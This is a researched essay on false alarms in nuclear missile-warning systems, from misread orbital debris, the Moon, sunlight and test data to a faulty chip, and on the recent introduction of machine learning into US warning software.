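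When an object is about to re-enter, a difference of 0.1 km/s in its computed speed can change whether its computed path reaches the ground. An object in a circular orbit at a height of 150 kilometres travels at 7.82 km/s. The table shows where the computer would predict an object flying level at that height to land if it calculated a slightly lower speed and ignored air resistance.

| Computed shortfall from orbital speed (km/s) | Distance to computed impact point (km) |
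|---|---|
| 0.04 | No impact |
| 0.05 | 16,200 |
| 0.1 | 9,400 |
| 0.2 | 6,200 |
| 0.5 | 3,700 |
| 1.0 | 2,500 |

An ellipse is symmetrical about its highest point, so the same error also produces a false launch point, equally far behind the object. A computer can therefore report both a launch and an impact for something that left the ground years ago. Errors in the angle of flight have a similar effect. If a computer wrongly calculates that an object at full orbital speed is descending at 2 degrees, it will predict an impact about 4,600 kilometres ahead. At 5 degrees, the predicted distance is about 1,700 kilometres.

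### How a decaying object differs from a warhead

The orbit of a decaying object stays almost level until the last few minutes. Orbital figures in a NASA history of satellite break-ups imply that a Soviet Mars probe stranded close to the Earth in October 1962 travelled some 670,000 kilometres each day and lost about 6 kilometres of height, a slope of roughly one in 110,000.

A warhead comes down much more steeply. On the path that gives the greatest range for its speed, it falls at an angle of 45° − φ/4, where φ is the range angle from the earlier formula. The warhead figures below use both formulas.

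| Object | Speed (km/s) | Angle below the horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead after a flight of 1,000 km | 3.0 | 43° |
| Warhead after a flight of 2,400 km | 4.4 | 40° |
| Warhead after a flight of 7,500 km | 6.7 | 28° |
| Decaying object entering the atmosphere | 7.8 | Well under 1° |
| Meteoroid | 11 or more | Any |

An SLBM fired from a submarine a couple of thousand kilometres offshore travels a little over half as fast as an object falling out of orbit, and it descends at about 40 degrees, while the object's path is almost level. A velocity error of 0.1 km/s can make an orbiting object look like a very long-range missile, but it would take a larger error to make one look like an SLBM.

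Early-warning software could mistake falling debris for a missile in several ways. Air resistance sharply slows an object falling out of orbit in its final minutes and bends its path downwards, so its speed briefly matches a warhead's. A program that leaves out air resistance would misinterpret that slowing. The computer might also join radar echoes from two different objects into one track. If the echoes were 10 seconds and 40 kilometres apart, it would calculate a speed of 4 km/s. Software that dismissed every shallow track would risk missing a real attack, because a submarine can fire a missile on a low, fast path.

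A radar has little time to collect more echoes, because an object 150 kilometres up rises above its horizon only about 1,400 kilometres away and, at orbital speed, is overhead three minutes later.

### Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre rang William Odom, the White House military assistant, and put him on a threat assessment conference. One of three radars on the US West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile, due to land 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres) off Oregon. The radar stood at Mount Hebo, near the Oregon coast. The system gave the report "high confidence", as Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, later that day. (The SIOP was the US plan for nuclear war.)

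Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should then have started a more urgent call, known as NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered it, but the duty officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

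The duty officer's decision was sensible, but it broke procedure and rested partly on the fact that nothing had exploded. The predicted impact point, in open water, was also an odd target for an attack, though a small error in the track could have moved it ashore. Odom thought he could have put the president on the line at once, but doubted it would have helped, because the data were too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

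#### What did the radar track?

A year later, Hart and Goldwater blamed a rocket body close to re-entry. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also describes it as an incoming space object.

However, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, White House correspondence written two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote that the cause was still undetermined. Investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. A decaying Soviet object could have been responsible, but further investigation had made that "look less probable". He added that the cause might remain uncertain indefinitely, and that the software ought to distinguish decaying objects from SLBMs.

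Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote a year after Odom, and in that time investigators could have matched the track to a particular rocket body, perhaps after improving the estimate of when and where it re-entered. But the senators gave the event one sentence, without naming the object or giving evidence. Odom, writing much closer to the event, reported that investigators had considered the rocket-body explanation and had begun to doubt it.

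The contradiction may come from a mix-up with another incident. In his first memo, Odom mentioned that a few weeks earlier PARCS, a large radar in North Dakota, had also reported a positive track with high confidence. The Pentagon's operations staff later told him that the radar had been following an object falling out of orbit. That case is better explained than Mount Hebo, but it is not among the four threat assessment conferences that the senators listed for 1979 and 1980, presumably because officers resolved it at a lower level. Someone might later have attached the explanation for one alarm to the other, though neither Odom nor the senators give direct evidence of this.

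The disagreement affects what engineers would have needed to fix. If the radar did track a rocket body, its software failed to make a distinction it was supposed to make, and a better test of speed and angle might have prevented the alarm. If it tracked something else, or linked unrelated echoes, that test might not have helped. Mount Hebo's radar was old, and the Air Force planned to replace it with PAVE PAWS, a newer type that steers its beam electronically. Replacing the radar could remove the fault without anyone learning what it was. Anyone who now uses the alarm as an example of misread debris, including as training data for a classifier, is relying on the senators' one sentence.

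### Did a Mars probe cause an alarm in the Cuban missile crisis?

The Soviet Union launched the Mars probe mentioned above on 24 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. Its rocket failed to send it out of Earth orbit, and the spacecraft and its upper stage broke up. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* traces the claim that this alarmed the United States to Bernard Lovell, the director of the Jodrell Bank observatory in England. Lovell wrote in 1968 that the explosion had led the United States to believe that "a massive ICBM attack" was under way.

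Lovell was an eminent astronomer, but he did not work in the US warning system, and he was writing six years later. The closest thing to a primary source is a notice of 31 October 1962 to US tracking stations about debris from the break-up of "62 Beta Iota", a designation that matches the Mars probe in NASA's catalogue. The notice is good evidence that Americans knew about the debris, but not that anybody took it for missiles. Phillips added that NORAD's command post logs for those days were still classified, possibly to hide the reaction, though the logs might equally record no reaction.

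The sources also disagree about when the spacecraft broke up. Phillips writes that it exploded shortly after it reached orbit on 24 October. NASA dates both the break-up and the official decay to 29 October, the day after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. If NASA's date is right, the debris came after the most dangerous days of the crisis, though US forces were still on high alert.

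NASA's date is also uncertain. The entry lists the time and place of the break-up as unknown, and no fragments were catalogued before 11 November. The last orbit listed for the intact object dates from 24 October, only about 80 minutes after launch. The break-up could therefore have happened at any time in the next five days, including the night that Phillips describes. Some fragments stayed in orbit after the official decay on 29 October. Trackers had catalogued 24 by mid-December, and the last came down in February 1963.

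A cloud of fragments could look like a group of warheads. At a height of 200 kilometres, slowing a fragment by about 36 metres per second is enough to bring it down into the thick atmosphere within half an orbit. The largest change of direction that NASA lists for the catalogued fragments, 0.6 degrees, implies a sideways velocity change of about 80 metres per second, so some pieces probably did fall soon after the explosion. The story is possible, but it is unproven because no available record shows a radar reporting the pieces as missiles.

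Satellites caused or contributed to two alarms during the crisis, on the morning and evening of 28 October. Phillips took the details from the political scientist Scott Sagan's research. Shortly before nine in the morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and told NORAD to expect an impact 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole network. It stood down after no explosion followed and the operators explained their mistake. Overlapping radars that could have revealed the error were not working, and the office that normally warned the station of passing satellites had been given other work during the crisis.

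That evening a radar at Laredo, Texas, which had just begun operating, misidentified a satellite as two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD took the call more seriously because it thought it came from Moorestown. Moorestown did not contradict the warning, and by the time NORAD's commander heard of it, no impact had been reported. Both satellites were in orbit rather than falling, and a list of expected passes would probably have explained them. The crisis had brought new stations and crews into service early and left them without that list, one of their main aids.

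### Natural fireballs

Meteoroids are easier to distinguish from missiles because they enter the atmosphere at 11 km/s or more, faster than any ballistic missile. The greater concern is that their flash and shock wave might be mistaken for a nuclear explosion.

On 6 June 2002 a small asteroid, probably between 5 and 10 metres across, exploded in the atmosphere over the Mediterranean between Crete and Libya. US satellites recorded the flash, and early estimates put the energy at about that of the Hiroshima bomb. India and Pakistan were then in a military standoff. Brigadier General Simon Worden of US Space Command warned that summer that the same asteroid, arriving a few hours earlier at the same latitude, could have exploded over one of them. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour and Kashmir is about 53 degrees east of the explosion, so the asteroid would have had to arrive about three and a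 half hours earlier to explode there. Worden said that, as far as he knew, neither country had sensors that could distinguish an asteroid from a bomb, and he feared that the resulting panic might start a nuclear war.

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a characteristic double flash, a burst of gamma rays and radioactive debris. Suitable satellites can check for the flash within seconds. A country without them would have to wait for other evidence, such as seismic readings, reports from the ground and the absence of radioactivity. Worden's scenario also depends on leaders retaliating for a single explosion with no sign of a missile or aircraft, and he had no evidence that Indian or Pakistani leaders would have done so.

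A much larger asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 with roughly 30 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. It broke windows across the region and injured well over a thousand people, but led to no known nuclear alert. This is some reassurance about Russia in peacetime, but weaker evidence of how a country with fewer sensors would react during a crisis.

A large fireball might also partly resemble the nuclear explosions that Soviet leaders had to wait for before ordering a launch. But it would have to coincide with a missile alarm and register on the detectors as a nuclear explosion, which is very unlikely.

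### When a warning satellite stops working

Debris that nobody is tracking can also endanger a warning system. If a fragment disabled a warning satellite, the satellite's owner might suspect that an enemy had disabled it before a first strike. Vitaly Adushkin and colleagues at Russian research institutes argued in 2016 that collisions with military satellites could provoke political or even armed conflict, because the owner could hardly establish the cause quickly. They pointed to sudden, unexplained failures of defence satellites, which they attributed to either unrecorded debris strikes or hostile action.

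Satellites also fail because of faulty electronics, exploding batteries and leftover fuel, but the point about slow diagnosis is well supported. Of the 26 break-ups that NASA lists for 2018 to 2021, 18 have no known cause, even though investigators had months or years to study most of them. A satellite that goes silent may leave even less evidence than one that breaks apart.

NASA's list of collisions in orbit includes a debris strike on the French satellite Cerise in 1996, the crash between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009, damage to a solar panel on Europe's Sentinel-1A in 2016, and a strike on China's Yunhai 1-02 in March 2021. Outside observers did not learn what caused the Yunhai break-up until that August.

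All four collisions happened between about 660 and 800 kilometres up, where debris is dense. Most warning satellites spend most of their time far higher. Those in geosynchronous orbit, at about 36,000 kilometres, have fewer objects around them, and those objects tend to move in much the same direction, at lower relative speeds. Newer US missile-tracking satellites in low orbits are more exposed, but there are many of them, so losing one would reduce coverage less.

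The Soviet Union repeatedly lost warning satellites without any known nuclear alarm. Cosmos 1124, an early-warning satellite launched in August 1979, blew itself up after 12 days. NASA lists 17 such self-destructions between 1977 and 1984 among Soviet satellites in the same type of long, high orbit, most or all of which were probably warning satellites. Two happened in July and August 1983, a very tense year. However, Soviet controllers knew that these satellites carried explosive charges, so they had a ready explanation for the losses, which a country whose satellite was hit by debris would not have.

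A communications failure in the United States gives a better idea of how officers might react to a sudden loss of data. On 24 November 1961 the Strategic Air Command lost all its links to NORAD and to the three missile-warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. Phillips explains that its officers could think of only two causes, an enemy attack or the simultaneous failure of several supposedly independent lines. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. The crew of a bomber flying near the Greenland radar then contacted the station by radio and reported that there had been no attack. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

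People have also mistaken sensor interference for hostile action. Phillips mentions a fire at a broken gas pipeline that Americans mistook for a Soviet laser jamming an infrared satellite. According to an undated list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, sensing equipment on a passing scientific satellite, Interkosmos-19, drowned out the Murmansk radar in August 1981, and the system sent warning information to command posts. The list is a weak source, but the mechanism is plausible because radars and satellites can use similar radio frequencies.

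The loss of a satellite would not produce a missile track or a threat fan. An attack would still have to show up on the remaining satellites or on radar, so commanders would have reason to wait. The greater danger is a second false alarm while the satellite is out of action. In three of the four false alarms that Forden examined, officials decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Without that check, a false alarm from radar would be harder to dismiss, and the satellite's owner would already have a reason to suspect an enemy.

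### More debris, better catalogues

The number of objects that could cause such a mistake has grown. At the end of 2024, surveillance networks were tracking about 40,000 objects in orbit, of which about 11,000 were active satellites, according to the European Space Agency's 2025 report on the space environment. Intact satellites and rocket bodies were re-entering the atmosphere more than three times a day on average, as well as fragments.

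Break-ups at low altitude can abruptly increase the rate at which debris falls. When Russia destroyed its old satellite Cosmos 1408 in a weapons test on 15 November 2021, about 480 kilometres up, trackers catalogued 1,760 fragments. NASA counted 990 still in orbit the following May. The other 770 had fallen in about six months, roughly four a day. China's 2007 test against the satellite Fengyun-1C produced 3,532 catalogued fragments, but about 850 kilometres up, where the air is much thinner. Only about 700 of them had fallen after 15 years.

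Operators can compare a new radar track with the catalogue and discard known objects. This works well for satellites in stable orbits, and would probably have explained the Laredo alarm. The paths of decaying objects are harder to predict, because the density of the upper atmosphere varies and the drag on an object changes as it tumbles. A common rule of thumb is that the predicted time of re-entry can be wrong by about a fifth of the time remaining. One hour before the expected re-entry, that is 12 minutes either way, or about 5,600 kilometres along the path.

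Trackers know the tilt and orientation of an object's orbit much more accurately than its position along that orbit. A radar track in the same plane as a rocket body due to re-enter that day is probably the rocket body, even if it arrives ten minutes early. Catalogues can therefore help identify large old objects, even though predictions of where they will fall are poor.

Catalogues of orbiting objects help least just after a break-up. Cataloguing the Mars probe's debris took nearly two weeks from the date NASA gives for the explosion. After a Soviet rocket stage broke up in March 1965, official cataloguing did not begin for six weeks. Modern networks are faster, but they still need repeated observations to establish a new orbit, and some low fragments will fall before that happens. Attacks on satellites during a war could create many such fragments when commanders were most worried about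 missiles.

The warning crews also need to receive the catalogue in a usable form. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* reports that in August 2015 a Russian radar in the space-surveillance network sent false information to the early-warning command post, and that the two systems' crews were not ready to work together. If that account is right, the connection between the systems caused some of the confusion it was meant to prevent.

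Better catalogues have probably offset much of the risk added by the growing number of large, known objects in orbit. The two reported cases of an object falling from orbit being mistaken for a missile both date from 1979, when far fewer objects were in orbit and radars and computers were much cruder. But the United States has not published recent counts of its warning conferences like those the Senate released in 1980, so outsiders cannot calculate how often debris still causes false alarms.

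## What did warning software get wrong before machine learning?

Odom thought that the software behind the Mount Hebo alarm should have distinguished a decaying object from an SLBM. By then computers had been sorting radar echoes for almost twenty years and had made some serious mistakes. A classifier is software that sorts what a sensor detects into categories, such as missile, satellite launch or debris. Engineers wrote the rules for early classifiers by hand, while modern ones often learn their categories from examples.

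The filter for the US Defense Support Program satellites is one example of such rules. According to Forden and colleagues, each infrared sensor records the light from a patch of the Earth about a kilometre wide. Software removes the slowly changing part of the signal, which is mostly background, and keeps whatever exceeds a fixed threshold. It then compares each patch's reading with those from ten seconds earlier and later. In ten seconds, a missile will usually move to another patch while a sunlit cloud will hardly move, so the software discards signals that stay in the same patch. It treats anything that passes these tests as a possible missile, even if it is harmless.

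The known failures had three main causes. Some alarms came from real signals that the designers' rules did not cover, others from test data that reached the live system, and one from a broken component.

### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a US warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising Moon.

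The warning system probably confused the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, with much closer missiles because of the way radar times echoes. A pulse takes about 0.03 seconds to reach an object 5,000 kilometres away and return, so a radar with that range can send some 30 pulses a second. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, during which the radar sends more than 70 further pulses. A computer that matches the echo to the latest pulse will calculate a distance of less than 5,000 kilometres. The Moon's surface also curves away from the Earth by about 1,700 kilometres between the centre of its disc and the edge, so its echoes return over a spread of delays, which might have looked like many separate objects.

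Accounts of the reaction conflict. Wright found some in which officers calmly checked the system and others that describe a "sense of panic". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles and says that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) is better sourced, since it draws on a formerly top-secret official history, and it says only that people quickly understood the report to be false.

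Scientists fixed the problem within a few weeks. Moonrise is easy to predict, but the system's designers had not considered it. The 99.9 per cent figure can only have measured how well the echoes fitted the designers' description of an attack, not the chance that the echoes had a cause the designers had left out.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko ("Eye"), reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five. US-Soviet relations were very bad, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre south of Moscow.

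The satellites followed elliptical orbits that took them more than 30,000 kilometres above northern Europe. Podvig's history of the system explains that because they could not detect a missile against the Earth's surface, they watched the US missile fields at a low angle so that a rising missile would appear against black space. The low angle was also meant to limit reflected sunlight, because light from low clouds had to pass through a long stretch of air, which absorbed some of it, before reaching the satellite.

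Forden and colleagues think that this precaution backfired. In their reconstruction, the Sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and the Malmstrom missile base in Montana lined up that night, which can happen near the equinox. High clouds above the base, with little air above them to absorb the light, reflected it towards the satellite like mirrors. The reflections were far brighter than ordinary scattered sunlight and resembled the glow of a missile's exhaust. The number of reported launches rose as more clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

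Forden and colleagues offer the clouds as a guess, which is hard to reconcile with the time of day. Midnight in Moscow was early afternoon in Montana, so the Sun was high, but a mirror-like reflection at such a shallow angle needs the Sun near the horizon. The light may have reached the sensor in some other way. The official finding does not depend on the exact geometry. According to Podvig, a high-level commission reportedly told the defence minister that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions.

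#### What the computer did and what Petrov did

The computer classified the signal without human help. Podvig wrote on the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that the satellites' designers were particularly proud of this. The system then automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, and apparently on to the General Staff. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, however, only the satellite subsystem misfired and no false warning reached the higher command posts. But Forden and colleagues point out that Petrov's own account suggests the General Staff were calling him for more information. Both versions could be partly right if the alarm went up as unconfirmed satellite data rather than as a formal warning from the whole system.

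Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, because such checks look for broken parts and nothing had broken. The crew could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says instead that poor weather made a visual check impossible, and that readings from other Oko satellites matched the alarm. If they did match, they were weak confirmation, because those satellites used the same method and software.

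Petrov reported that the alarm was false, though he later put the odds at "50/50". He mainly reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, or fire them all from one base. He also doubted that the United States would attack out of the blue, even in such a tense year. The system was new and known to give false alarms, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. According to Chatham House, he first became suspicious because the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, which should not have been possible in those conditions.

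Petrov had no supporting data from radar either, but at that stage this was only weak evidence against an attack. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, so they would have detected nothing during the first half of a real missile's 30-minute flight.

The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geostationary orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, so at least one view would be free of reflections at any moment. Engineers also changed the older satellites' hardware and software to filter out reflections.

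#### Would others have dismissed the alarm?

Podvig praises Petrov's decision, which is popularly credited with saving the world, but argues that the alarm would probably have ended harmlessly without it. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project article explains that there were at least three command centres above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig found no evidence that its officers were preparing to treat this one as real. Even if they had treated it as real, they and the political leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command, which does not launch any missiles.

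*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, takes a harsher view of Petrov's role. It relies largely on Vasily Lata, a retired general, who said that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet part of the decision-making system. It adds that Petrov's duty was to report the alarm, while the main warning centre would check it against other sensors. Lata's claim is doubtful, because the Soviet military had formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982. The description of Petrov's duty agrees with Podvig's account of the chain of command. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a history of Oko's successor, also thinks that officers higher up could well have called off the alarm.

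In 2022 Podvig called it certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called it likely. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the higher command centres had Petrov's report and so did not judge the alarm independently. Podvig also accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. But his main argument depends on Soviet launch procedure, and it would still hold if every officer that night had believed the computer.

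### Bad rules for real missiles

Soviet radar software also mistook harmless missile flights for attacks. On 30 July 1978, a station near Irkutsk, in Siberia, tracked a planned Chinese test launch towards the Taklamakan desert in western China. The program issued a missile-attack warning, then corrected it 25 seconds later. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* attributes the error to a shortage of computer memory. To save space, the program used a simplified outline of Soviet territory that did not match the real border, and the missile's target was close enough to the border for the mismatch to cause a false warning.

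In September 1985 a radar at Balkhash, in Kazakhstan, triggered a warning about one of the Soviet Union's own test missiles. The missile was flying at a height of 4,000 kilometres, about three times the usual peak of an ICBM's path. The command post's routine for recognising Soviet missiles did not work on this one.

The list also includes two cases of radio noise from the Sun, in April 1980 and December 1982. In both, the system correctly reported powerful interference, but an enemy trying to blind the radars could also have produced it. The Interkosmos-19 satellite caused a similar problem in 1981. The list gives little evidence for its individual entries, though its accounts of two other false alarms, in January 1978 and March 1979, largely agree with Podvig's.

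### Test data in the live system

Those two alarms came from simulated missiles. Engineers and crews need realistic data to test a warning system. If the data reach the live system, its software cannot recognise them as false unless they carry a label.

In January 1978, the commander of the Irkutsk station demonstrated the system to a visiting senior Communist Party official by running the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to all the higher command centres, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated impact.

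In March 1979 a crew was testing a reserve computer with a reference trajectory, the calculated path of a missile from a US base to a Soviet city. The crew switched the computer to combat mode without waiting for confirmation that the trajectory was disconnected, and the system processed the trajectory as a real missile. Podvig notes that the false alarm did not activate the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

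The United States made a similar mistake on a larger scale on 9 November 1979. NORAD had scheduled a test of new warning software at its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test simulated a third world war on a backup computer that was supposed to be off-line. The simulated attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and its backup command post.

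Press reports at the time said that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many later accounts repeat the claim. The National Security Archive calls the claim a distortion, because the data came from test software and reached the warning display "inexplicably". In March 1980 Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

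At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. The test data ran for three minutes, but NORAD took eight minutes to report that it was confident there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

The officers found the error by checking the raw satellite data behind the display and contacting the radar stations. Forden recounts that neither showed any missiles. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the screens showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, just what the officers had trained for. Petrov's argument that an attack would involve far more missiles would have made this alarm look more convincing.

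Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. It got a separate test facility afterward. In 1981 the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, thought the changes should prevent a repeat.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a fault arose after the software had finished analysing the sensor data. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. Hart and Goldwater explained that these messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the machine that assembled the messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

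The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. NORAD's officers had no indication of a launch, and no display of what their own system was sending out. Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and differed from post to post. A White House fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980) emphasised that the sensors with direct links to the command posts also showed nothing.

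This alarm may also be the source of a famous story about the November 1979 alarm. The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Forden puts that day's alarm shortly before nine in the morning. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the chip could produce a number like 2,200, but not 250. Gates was retelling someone else's memory and may have combined two events.

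Investigators never fully settled the cause. NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June by running its system in the same configuration, which led the Strategic Air Command to send its bomber crews to their aircraft a second time. But in July the defence secretary told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

Besides fixing the chip, engineers therefore changed the routine message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, added checks for corrupted data, and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages. The command posts also kept a telephone line open so that people could contradict a false display immediately. In 1985 the GAO put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million.

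### Which evidence could a classifier have used?

The people who caught these errors used several kinds of evidence. Software could have used some of it if its designers had supplied the right data and rules.

| Alarm | Evidence against it | Could a classifier have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Checks of the system (accounts differ) | Yes, if given the Moon's position |
| Chinese test, July 1978 | The missile's predicted impact point | Yes, with an accurate map |
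| US test data, 1979 | No missiles in the raw satellite and radar data | Yes, with a separate link to the sensors |
| | Low political tension | Not from sensor data |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Silent sensors, random numbers, disagreement between posts | Yes, but only by checking the outgoing messages |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Only five missiles, from one base | Yes, with a rule about the size of attacks |
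| | No launch in the sensor picture | Perhaps, with better image analysis |
| | A new, unreliable system and an unlikely surprise attack | Not from sensor data |

Chatham House points out that engineers could program a warning system to dismiss apparent attacks by only a few missiles, but that they cannot foresee every situation. Such a rule would have dismissed the 1983 alarm but not the one in November 1979. It might also have dismissed a real attack by a few missiles on a capital or a command post. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches in 1983, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake, although on Podvig's account it would still have waited for explosions.

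Better classification alone would not have prevented the alarms caused by test data. The simulated missiles of 1979 were designed with the features of real ones, so even a perfect classifier would have labelled them an attack. The system needed a reliable record of where its data came from. In 1980 the classification was already correct, but the machine that passed it on was faulty.

The remaining evidence came from what people knew about politics and their own equipment. Podvig found that Soviet operators widely considered their warning systems unreliable and tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions. This distrust helped them reject false alarms, but it could also have led them to reject a warning of a real attack.

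## Where is machine learning entering missile warning?

In machine learning, engineers collect labelled examples, called training data, instead of writing rules by hand. An algorithm then adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for Chatham House, explains that written rules give the same answer every time, and people can trace the reasons for it. Messmer adds that a neural network, which learns patterns from data, can take in more information than a person could, but people have difficulty working out why it gave a particular answer.

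*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises US Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction divides the work into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise, such as auroras and solar glare, and from known satellites. Discrimination means separating threatening launches from harmless ones, and notification means sending the result to command centres. Operators can improve performance at any of these tasks by accepting more "anomalous" reports, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". The instruction dates from 2011, the released copy has gaps, and newer rules may have replaced it, so outsiders don't know what the current rules allow software to do.

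Accounts of AI in US nuclear command systems seem to conflict. Breaking Defense (2025) described nuclear command and control as the one area that had "remained off-limits" while the US military tried AI almost everywhere else. By March 2025, Pentagon leaders saw AI in nuclear command and control as a critical tool for deterrence, according to Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that AI is already in some components of the wider command and communications system, which includes early warning. These accounts are compatible if the military has kept AI out of launch decisions but allowed its use on sensor data.

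### Software in service

The clearest example is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the Space Force's new ground system for infrared warning satellites. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted a version of it for operational use by the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. SciTec (2025), which developed the processing software, said this version used AI and machine learning in every layer of the system. The company said that these techniques, together with new image processing and signal detection, were "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system", so that it could detect stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

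The announcement was a press release from a company about to be sold, and it did not specify which tasks the machine learning performs. A learned filter that cleans up an image is a much smaller change than a learned classifier used to inform officers whether a rocket is an ICBM. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, mentioned better accuracy, longer tracking and faster detection in its own account of the delivery, but not AI.

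Neither account gives a false-alarm rate. The rate matters because if sensitivity improves but the ability to tell attacks from harmless events does not, operators will have more harmless events to sort. SciTec's software may have improved both, but the company has published nothing that would let an outsider check.

FORGE's part in nuclear warning is also still growing. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from Space Systems Command, Sodders writes that the centre where FORGE first entered service provides intelligence on missile events within a theatre, or region of military operations. By early 2027 FORGE is due to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission Sodders calls "no-fail". Regional missiles arrive quickly, so under the 2011 instruction theatre commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For strategic warning, which is the squadron's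 role, the same instruction, as quoted by Hayes, allows "little room for error". A good record in the theatre role would therefore not show that the software was ready for the strategic one.

The Space Force also plans to feed data from its early-warning radars into FORGE, so that operators can match a satellite detection with a radar track. This should help them recognise a harmless object sooner. However, dual phenomenology depends on two kinds of sensor that seldom fail together, and if one program processed both sets of data, a software fault could affect both at once. Separate paths from each sensor to the warning teams would reduce that risk, but the Space Force's public descriptions of FORGE do not mention them.

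Space Systems Command awarded SciTec a further $259 million in April 2025 for the framework the applications run on, and the company promised four more major deliveries within two years. "By design we should never be done," the programme's manager told Sodders. Frequent updates let engineers correct mistakes quickly, but any update can change how the system sorts events, so crews need to test each one away from the live displays, as NORAD learned in November 1979.

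### The call for a "Synthesis Engine"

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies to propose AI software that would turn scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, set a deadline of 24 September 2026. The software would combine radar and satellite data with live video, maps and classified intelligence reports. It would then classify events and attribute them to particular actors or weapons.

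DIU set precise targets for speed. Results must reach the display within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Companies could strengthen their bids by proving that they could stay under two seconds during such a burst. DIU also invited companies to show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. The public text sets no maximum rate of false alarms or missed attacks, though classified requirements might.

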